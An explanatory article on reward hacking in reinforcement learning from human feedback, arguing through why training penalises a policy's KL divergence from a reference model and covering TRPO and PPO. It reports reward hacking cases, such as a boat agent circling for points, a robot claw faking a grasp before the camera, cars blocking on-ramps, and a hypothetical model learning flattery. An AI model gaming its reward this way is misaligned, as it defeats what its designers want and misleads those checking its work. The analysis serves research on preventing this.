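# Reward hacking as a reason to keep a trained policy close to a reference: the argument and its history

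## Policies, learned rewards and the distance between two models

Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that receive a high score, or reward, more likely. In training from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that has learned to predict what people prefer. That second model makes mistakes, and optimizing hard enough for a high reward will tend to find outputs that it overrates. The usual remedy is to keep the trained model close to an earlier version that its developers already trust, by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the two diverge. This penalty became a standard part of training language models between 2019 and 2023.

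### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning the thing under training is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in each situation. A language model fits this definition with little adjustment. The situation is the prompt plus whatever text the model has produced so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the policy $\pi$ gives

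$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The same network is therefore a policy over single tokens and a policy over complete responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used both views at once. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, treated every token as a time step, and gave a reward only for the finished summary.

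### Demonstrations, comparisons, reinforcement learning

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic recipe as three steps. The best-known example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations of good answers. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts paired with such answers, producing the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. Reinforcement learning starts from this model, and a frozen copy of it usually serves as the reference policy, the model that the trained policy is penalized for departing from.

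The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. To build the reward model, the team took the SFT model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$, and trained it on the pairs. The loss for one pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

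The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the predicted probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every score changes neither the probability nor the loss. The loss is computed only on responses that people have compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores any others.

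In the last stage, the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and answers about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and the policy is adjusted by PPO, an algorithm that limits the size of each update. No person judges these answers unless the team stops to collect new comparisons.

Reward models predict human preferences fairly well on text like their training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings had not been used in training. The models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time, while the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. But most of the comparisons involved outputs of the supervised models, so the result is little evidence of how well the reward models judge text that the supervised models would never write. Stiennon and colleagues doubted their own reward model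 because it had limited capacity and had seen only a small amount of data from a narrow range of summaries.

### What counts as reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The true reward measures what the designers want, and usually nobody can compute it. Reward hacking means increasing the proxy reward in ways that do not increase the true reward, or that lower it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms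 scores 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, but this depends on the robot having only a few fixed policies to choose from. They prove that when every randomised policy is allowed, a pair is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant.

Hackability is thus nearly universal, but it concerns only what could happen. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it does not determine whether the trained policy does good or harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines a proxy relative to a base policy, as a reward that correlates with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. The danger is that optimisation breaks the correlation and leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. This is closer to the position of a developer whose reward model learned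 mostly from an SFT model's outputs.

### Wrong scores and wrong targets

Some reward hacking exploits errors in a learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then compared how human judges and reward models rated the two versions. When the edits shortened a summary, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy can exploit this error by padding its summaries. When the team trained a policy much harder against an earlier reward model, one summary of a post about taking up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in obscenities. The reward model rated such text highly, presumably because the comparisons it was trained on included nothing like it.

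Reward hacking can also occur without an error in the score. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such episodes, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers rewarded an agent with the game's own points. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats, and scored about 20% higher than human players. The game counted the points correctly, but they didn't measure whether the boat finished the race, which was what the researchers wanted.

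The classic argument for staying near a reference policy assumes that a learned reward is reliable near its training data and unreliable far from it. The points counter in CoastRunners is equally accurate in the lagoon and on the course, so the argument gives no reason to distrust it more in one place than the other. The same is true, at least in the simplest case, of verifiable rewards, which are computed by a program such as an answer checker.

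In a 2017 experiment, people compared video clips of a robot claw, and a reward model learned from their choices. The claw ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The human judgements were themselves wrong, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have rewarded the trick. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish the gap between the labels and what people intend from the gap between the reward model and the labels. Their experiments measure only the second.

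The literature uses "reward hacking" more loosely than this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, uses the term for four mechanisms: exploiting a learned reward, gaming visible test cases, manipulating the environment in which code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures.

### Overoptimisation and Goodhart's law

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward overoptimisation among the synonyms and near-synonyms of reward hacking. The term is more useful as a name for a measured pattern in which the proxy reward keeps rising during training while the true reward rises, levels off and then falls. Observing the fall requires measuring the true reward, and human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labellers and called its score the gold reward. Reward hacking can occur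 without this pattern, for example when a policy pads its answers but also improves them, so that the true reward never falls.

Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is broader than either term because it also applies outside machine learning. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective.

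Goodhart's law leaves open how a measure fails, and the remedy depends on the kind of failure. Gao and colleagues borrow a taxonomy of failures, two of which matter most here. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy then partly selects for noise, so the true reward is lower than the proxy suggests. Under Gao and colleagues' assumptions about the noise, the true reward still rises, so regressional Goodhart alone cannot cause a decline. In extremal Goodhart, which can cause one, optimisation pushes outputs outside the range the reward model was trained on, and features that used to accompany quality, such as length, stop doing so. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the declines they measured. Limiting the policy's distance from the reference might prevent this kind of failure, provided that this distance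 is a fair guide to distance from the reward model's training data.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The measure of distance is nearly always the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The calculation takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's for each output, then averages these values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

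Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a plain summary A, a terser summary B, and a garbled text C that the reward model overrates. Training has moved half of the policy's probability to C.

| Response | Reference | Policy | ln(policy / reference) | Term in KL(policy ‖ reference) | Term in KL(reference ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.30 | −0.676 | −0.203 | 0.399 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.693 | −0.139 | 0.277 |
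| C | 0.01 | 0.50 | 3.912 | 1.956 | −0.039 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 1.614 | 0.637 |

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 would give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A log ratio of one nat means that the policy makes an output *e* times (about 2.7 times) as probable as the reference does. A divergence of 1.614 nats means that the policy makes its own outputs about 5 times as probable as the reference does, on a geometric average.

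Swapping the two distributions gives 0.637 instead of 1.614, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. The order also matters in practice. If a policy gives A a probability of 0.99, B a probability of 0 and C a probability of 0.01, KL(policy ‖ reference) is only 0.51 nats, but KL(reference ‖ policy) is infinite because the reference often produces B and the policy never does.

The penalty uses KL(policy ‖ reference). Stiennon and colleagues wrote the full reward as

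$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

and the last term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is β times the KL divergence. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and for a given β the best policy has an exact formula. With β at 0.1, response C in the table loses 0.39 points of reward, while A gains 0.07. The cost falls mainly on producing what the reference hardly ever produces, and much less on dropping something that it does produce. For protection against an overrated response this is the natural direction, since the reward model scores only what the policy writes.

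The names for the two directions of KL divergence are not used consistently. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls KL(policy ‖ reference) the reverse KL, while Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use "reverse" for KL(reference ‖ policy). Checking which distribution comes first is safer than relying on the name.

### From single tokens to whole responses

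Since a response's probability is a product of token probabilities, its log ratio is a sum of token log ratios. The divergence between two policies over whole responses is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each step:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

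The formula compares the two models' probabilities for the next token at each position, given the text the policy has generated so far. These differences add up over a response, so an average of 0.05 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 200 tokens, which is a factor of about 22,000 in probability. A reported KL value means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or per response, and how long the responses are.

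In practice, researchers don't compute the sum over all possible responses, because there are infinitely many. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual substitute, which is to sample responses from the policy and average their log ratios. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence never is.

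Tang and Munos found that some open-source projects put a KL estimate directly into the loss and differentiated it, which in general does not give the gradient of the KL divergence. When the estimate is the plain log ratio, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty does nothing to hold the policy near the reference. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as Stiennon and colleagues did, avoids this error.

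## The argument, premise by premise

Subtracting β times the log ratio from the reward is a simple way to hold a policy near its reference. Papers usually give the reason for doing so in a sentence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, for example, write that the constraint keeps the model from moving too far from "the distribution on which the reward model is accurate". Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

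1. A learned reward is accurate mainly on outputs like those in its training data.
2. An optimiser seeks high scores, so it finds the outputs that the reward overrates.
3. Outputs that the reference policy makes likely lie where the reward is accurate, and KL divergence measures departure from them.
4. The reference policy itself behaves acceptably.
5. Useful improvement is available at a short distance from the reference.

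Therefore, training should penalise the policy's KL divergence from the reference.

Premises 1 and 2 explain why optimisation goes wrong. Premise 3 is the reason for using KL divergence, premise 4 implies that staying near the reference is safe, and premise 5 implies that the penalty's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. All five are matters of degree, so even if they hold, they support only the conclusion that some penalty is better than none, and don't determine the value of β.

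### Accuracy near the training data (premise 1)

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the risk of extrapolation as the gap between the reward model's error on responses like those in its training data and its error on responses from the optimised policy. Developers can measure the first error with held-out comparisons, but they need new labels to measure the second. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, trace overoptimisation to the lack of these labels. As evidence, they point out that methods that collect fresh feedback during training suffer less from overoptimisation.

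Premise 1 would be false if the reward model generalised well to all outputs, in which case the penalty would be unnecessary. It would also be false if the reward model were unreliable on its own training distribution. According to Zhao, this can happen when the rejected responses in the training pairs are all obviously bad, because the reward model may then learn to recognise a good format or a proper refusal but not subtle falsehoods. Staying close to the reference then gives little protection, since the reference already produces fluent falsehoods.

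The reward model's accuracy might also depend on the direction in which a policy moves, as well as how far it goes. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, making the current policy the new reference at regular intervals. Throughout the run, a larger gold reward model labelled the policy's own summaries, and the team measured how well the training reward model predicted those labels. After each change of reference, the reward rose quickly and levelled off, and then the predictions improved, so the reward model did not simply get worse as training went on. This suggests that distance alone does not determine accuracy, though the evidence comes from one small model in a synthetic setup.

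### The search for high scores (premise 2)

Optimisation finds errors in the reward model for the same reason that the winner of an auction tends to overpay. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) draw this comparison in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* for best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The effect is regressional Goodhart, and it grows with *n*.

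The errors need not be widespread. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues scored 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of scores, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true one. Once *n* reached about 50, a softer rule that did not always pick the top-scoring response earned about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-*n*. However, the softer rule had a large advantage because the team had tuned it using the true reward.

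For the true reward to fall, some bad outputs must score high. *Correlated Proxies* gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a policy controls a few autonomous cars among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. The trained policy used its cars to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block ramps this way, so the correlation observed in human traffic didn't show what would happen when cars did. The designers wrote this reward by hand, so premise 1 can apply to some untrained rewards.

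Premise 2 would be false if the highest-scoring outputs were the best ones. It would also fail in practice if high-scoring bad outputs were so rare that training never sampled one, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs the policy produces. A short training run with a weak optimiser may be safe for this reason alone.

### Likely outputs and KL divergence (premise 3)

One of the two claims in premise 3 is that the reference's likely outputs lie where the reward is accurate. This is most plausible when the reference, or a model much like it, generated the responses that people compared, as was mostly the case for InstructGPT. But developers often reuse public preference data with responses from other models. When the model that generated the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch. This helps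 only as far as the fine-tuned reference imitates the original source, and it learns from only the preferred half of the data.

The other claim is that KL divergence is the right measure of departure. The penalty depends only on how much more likely the policy makes an output than the reference did, so a harmless change of tone and a slide into gibberish receive the same penalty if the probability ratios are the same. The divergence is also an average, so it can stay small while a few outputs change a lot. Huang and colleagues argue that it is too weak to prevent overoptimisation. Premise 3 would be false if the reward's errors lay close to the reference in KL terms, or if the reward remained accurate in some directions far from it. In the second case the penalty would still prevent hacking, but it would also prevent improvements that the reward model could have guided.

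### An acceptable reference (premise 4)

The penalty pulls the policy towards whatever the reference does, good or bad. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not the direction of the change. According to the same paper, hacks must already be rare in the reference for a small divergence to imply that they stay rare.

An "acceptable" reference must therefore behave well enough on average that staying near it sacrifices little quality, and it must seldom produce outputs that the reward overrates. An SFT model can meet the first condition and miss the second. Suppose that it answers most questions well but flatters the user in one answer out of twenty, and that the reward model overrates flattery. The average quality is fine, but a modest push towards higher scores will make flattery common, and the penalty for that change will be very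 small.

### Improvement at short distance (premise 5)

If a better policy exists only far from the reference, the penalty rules it out along with the hacks. The cost of reaching one depends on how often the reference already produces the desired kind of answer. Raising the frequency of some kind of answer from $p$ to $q$ requires a KL divergence of at least

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

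Raising the share of one kind of answer from 10% to 50% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.51 nats, while raising it from one in a million to 50% requires at least 6.2. The penalty depends only on these probabilities, so it is as large for a valuable new kind of answer as for an equally rare hack. Premise 5 is therefore plausible when training makes a model do more reliably what it already does sometimes, but doubtful when the aim is to teach it something new.

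The summarisation experiments by Ackermann and colleagues give mixed evidence. Without reinforcement learning, the 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat those in the dataset 17.8% of the time, as scored by the gold reward model. Training with a fixed KL penalty raised this to 62.2%, so the policy could improve a good deal under the penalty. Repeatedly moving the reference to the current policy raised it to 78.1%. Weakening the fixed penalty did not match that result, so the extra distance from the original model can't be the whole explanation. Moving the reference brought no gain for one of the four models they tested.

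### The policy that the penalty selects

The objective has an exact solution, which makes it possible to see what the penalty does without running any training. For a prompt $x$, the policy should maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

over all ways of distributing probability among the responses. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the expression in square brackets minus β, and β is the same for every response. So the expression in brackets must also be the same for every response that has any probability. Call this common value $c$. Solving for the policy gives

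$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{-c/\beta}$$

The last factor is a constant, and its value follows from the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. The result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Zhao proves this with a Lagrange multiplier, a more formal version of the same reasoning.

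A second step confirms that this policy is the maximum. Taking logarithms of the solution gives $r(x,y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \ln Z(x)$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Training with the penalty therefore amounts to moving the policy towards $\pi^*$, which Lambert calls the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10*.

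Several consequences follow. An output with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward, because the solution multiplies the reference probability and never adds to it. This is less protection than it sounds. As Zhao notes, language models usually give every token some probability, so whole responses have tiny probabilities instead of zero ones, and a large enough reward can make up for a tiny probability. The ratio between two responses, which *GARDO* (2025) uses to analyse reward hacking in image generators, shows how large:

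$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference makes a hack $10^{20}$ times less likely than an ordinary answer. With β at 0.1, the hack needs a reward only 4.6 points higher for the two to become equally likely.

The ratio also shows that only differences in reward matter, as in the loss that trains the reward model. Doubling every reward doubles these differences, which has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.1 may be a much stronger penalty in one project than in another.

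A very large β leaves the policy at the reference, and a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on whichever possible output has the highest proxy reward. For values in between, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) explains that no other policy with the same KL divergence has a higher expected proxy reward than the reweighted policy. This is a good property if the proxy is right, but if it is wrong, the formula is just as efficient at shifting probability towards outputs that the proxy scores too highly.

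The formula also doesn't cap how much more likely any single output can become, but an older proposal does. *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" as an alternative to maximising a utility function, since that function may leave out things its operators care about. A quantilizer ranks the actions from a trusted distribution and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. With $q$ at 0.1, an output that the reference produces once in 1,000 attempts can appear at most once in 100, whereas under the KL penalty it can become the usual answer.

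All this describes the optimum, which real training only approximates by sampling responses and adjusting the policy step by step. Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, who moved the reference, show that the difference can matter. Reweighting by exp(reward/β) several times in a row is the same as reweighting once with β divided by the number of rounds, so in theory moving the reference only weakens the penalty. In their experiments, however, using a weaker penalty did worse than moving the reference.

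### Three answers

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible answers. An ordinary answer has probability 0.90 under the reference policy, a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0. A good answer has probability 0.099 and proxy and true rewards of 1. A hack has probability 0.001, a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −5.

At β = 1 the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.718 and exp(3) = 20.09. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.900, 0.269 and 0.020, which sum to 1.189. Dividing by that sum gives the new probabilities: 0.757, 0.226 and 0.017. The expected true reward is then 0.226 × 1 + 0.017 × (−5), or about 0.142. The table gives the same calculation for other values of β.

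| β | Ordinary | Good | Hack | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Correlation of proxy and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.094 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.843 | 0.153 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.757 | 0.226 | 0.017 | 0.104 | 0.277 | 0.142 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.442 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 1.198 | 0.954 | −0.632 | −0.82 |

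The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward rises and then collapses. At first the policy gains mainly by giving the good answer more often, because it is 99 times as likely as the hack under the reference. But weakening the penalty multiplies the hack's probability by a larger factor than the good answer's, so the hack eventually catches up. At β = 0.5 the hack is about 200 times as likely as under the reference.

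This is a good proxy by the standard of *Correlated Proxies*, since its correlation with the true reward is 0.70 on the reference's own outputs. On the outputs of the policy trained at β = 0.5, the correlation is −0.82, although only the frequencies of the three answers have changed. As β falls, the expected true reward rises while the two rewards are positively correlated under the current policy, and it peaks where that correlation (the last column) passes through zero. The best penalty is therefore a β of about 1.18, which gives an expected true reward of 0.146. Below about 0.78, the trained policy is worse than the reference.

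A developer can't find these values from the proxy reward. Suppose the apparent hack is in fact an excellent answer, with a true reward of 3. The proxy is then exactly right, and the best β is as small as possible. If instead its true reward is −50, every value of β gives a worse policy than the reference, and the best choice is not to train. The probabilities, KL divergences and proxy rewards in the table are the same in all these cases, so the developer can't tell the cases apart using anything computed during training.

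The example depends just as much on premise 4. If the reference gives the hack 5% of the time instead of 0.1%, and the ordinary answer correspondingly less often, training with β = 2 raises the hack's frequency to 18%. The expected true reward drops from −0.15 under the reference to −0.77, and no other β improves on the reference either.

Theoretical results on how strong to make the penalty have the same problem. *Correlated Proxies* derives a suitable strength for a penalty based on a different divergence, χ² (chi-squared). This strength is proportional to $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty, but computing ρ requires the true reward.

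Khalaf and colleagues list four ways in which the true reward can respond to stronger optimisation: it can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. They present a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. As worded, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward. This is too broad, because the curve can turn more than once if the true reward alternates between good and bad towards the top of the proxy's range. The result holds when the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy increases, as in the three-answer example. The peak is then straightforward to find with some measurements of the true reward. Their method for finding it needs a one-off sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, and they suggest that a stronger but slower judge could supply the true scores.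 That judge's score is also a proxy, and the calibration will be wrong wherever the judge overrates the same outputs as the reward model.

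## Limiting each update: TRPO and PPO

InstructGPT's training limits the policy's movement in two ways. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the SFT model throughout the run, and PPO, the algorithm that updates the policy, limits how far each update moves it. PPO's limit comes from research on simulated robots and video games, where programs computed the rewards and the researchers wanted to stop a single bad update from ruining the policy.

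### Data from the previous policy

Reinforcement learning alternates between collecting data and improving the policy. Collecting data is often slow, so each batch should improve the policy as much as possible. But the data come from situations the previous policy reached, and a changed policy reaches different ones. Suppose a walking robot sometimes leans forward, and the data show that leaning speeds it up. A policy that leans at every step may soon reach postures the data do not cover, and fall over.

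The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the extra total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the expected total reward $\eta$ of a new policy $\tilde\pi$ in terms of the old policy's advantages:

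$$\eta(\tilde\pi) = \eta(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\tilde\pi}(s) \sum_a \tilde\pi(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_{\tilde\pi}(s)$ is how often the new policy visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Nobody knows these frequencies without running the new policy. The surrogate objective therefore uses the old policy's frequencies instead:

$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi) = \eta(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\, g(s)$$

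where $g(s)$ is the inner sum from the exact formula, the average advantage of the new policy's actions in state $s$. An algorithm can estimate the surrogate from data it already has. When the new policy equals the old one, the surrogate and the true expected reward have the same value and the same gradient. A small enough step that raises the surrogate therefore raises the true value too, but this doesn't settle how small the step must be.

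Kakade and Langford answered that question for one kind of step, in a method they called conservative policy iteration. The method first finds a policy $\pi'$ that usually picks actions with large advantages. Switching to $\pi'$ completely is risky, because improvement is certain only if $\pi'$ chooses better actions in every state. The method instead mixes the two policies, following $\pi'$ with probability α and the old policy otherwise. The expected total reward then rises by at least

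$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar A - \frac{2\alpha\gamma M}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

where $\bar A$ is the average advantage of the actions $\pi'$ chooses in the states the old policy visits, and $M$ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that $\pi'$ has in any state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, $\bar A$ = 0.1 and $M$ = 0.2, the bound guarantees an improvement for any α below 0.037. At α = 1 it permits a loss of up to 2.6.

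### TRPO

Mixtures of policies are awkward when the policy is a neural network. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any new policy, using KL divergence in place of α:

$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

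with $M$ now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. One of their proofs imagines the two policies running side by side and choosing the same action nearly all the time. The surrogate correctly values the first action on which they differ. It goes wrong only from the second difference onwards, and if differences are rare, two of them are much rarer than one. The error therefore shrinks faster than the step does.

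The right-hand side equals $\eta(\pi)$ when the policy does not change, so its maximum is at least $\eta(\pi)$. The policy that achieves this maximum has a true expected reward at least as high as the maximum. Repeating this maximization therefore never lowers the true expected reward.

The guarantee is too cautious to use directly. With γ = 0.99, $C$ is 39,600 times $M$, while the gain in the surrogate is at most 100 times $M$. The penalty therefore cancels any possible gain once the largest divergence in any state reaches about 0.0025 nats, and usually at a much smaller divergence. Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit δ on the divergence, and averaged the divergence over states instead of taking the largest. Each update approximates the surrogate by a linear function and the divergence by a quadratic, then finds the best step within the limit. This algorithm is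 called trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and the trust region is the set of policies within the limit.

These changes weaken the theory, since the average change can be small even when the policy changes a lot in a few states. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that one update under the averaged limit can reduce performance by at most an amount that depends on δ, which is a weaker guarantee.

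With δ = 0.01, TRPO trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. A similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient worked on the easier tasks but never produced hopping or walking forwards. The researchers wrote the rewards themselves as short formulas. The swimmer's, for instance, was its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. There was no reward model, so reward-model errors could not have been the reason for the limit.

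### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO is complicated to implement and doesn't suit networks that share parameters between the policy and other predictions. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps, with several passes over each batch of data. They wrote that making several passes with the standard objective often leads to "destructively large policy updates".

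Proximal policy optimization (PPO) runs the current policy to collect a batch, estimates the advantages, and makes several passes over the batch. The result then becomes the new "previous policy", and the next batch comes from it. During the passes, the algorithm tracks how much the probability of each sampled action has changed:

$$w = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Every ratio starts at 1. Maximising the average of $w$ times the advantage would push the ratios of good actions up without limit, so PPO maximises the average of

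$$\min\big(w A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action has an advantage of 2. At a ratio of 1 its term is 2, and at a ratio of 1.2 it is 2.4. At a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped product is 3 and the clipped product is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the term is min(3, 2.4) = 2.4. Beyond 1.2 the policy gains nothing by making the action still more likely.

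| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Term | Push on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | up |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | up |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | down |

Because PPO takes the smaller of the two products, it limits changes in only one direction. Once an action's probability has moved far enough in the direction that raises the objective, moving it further adds nothing. But if a good action has become less likely, or a bad one more likely, the full correction still applies.

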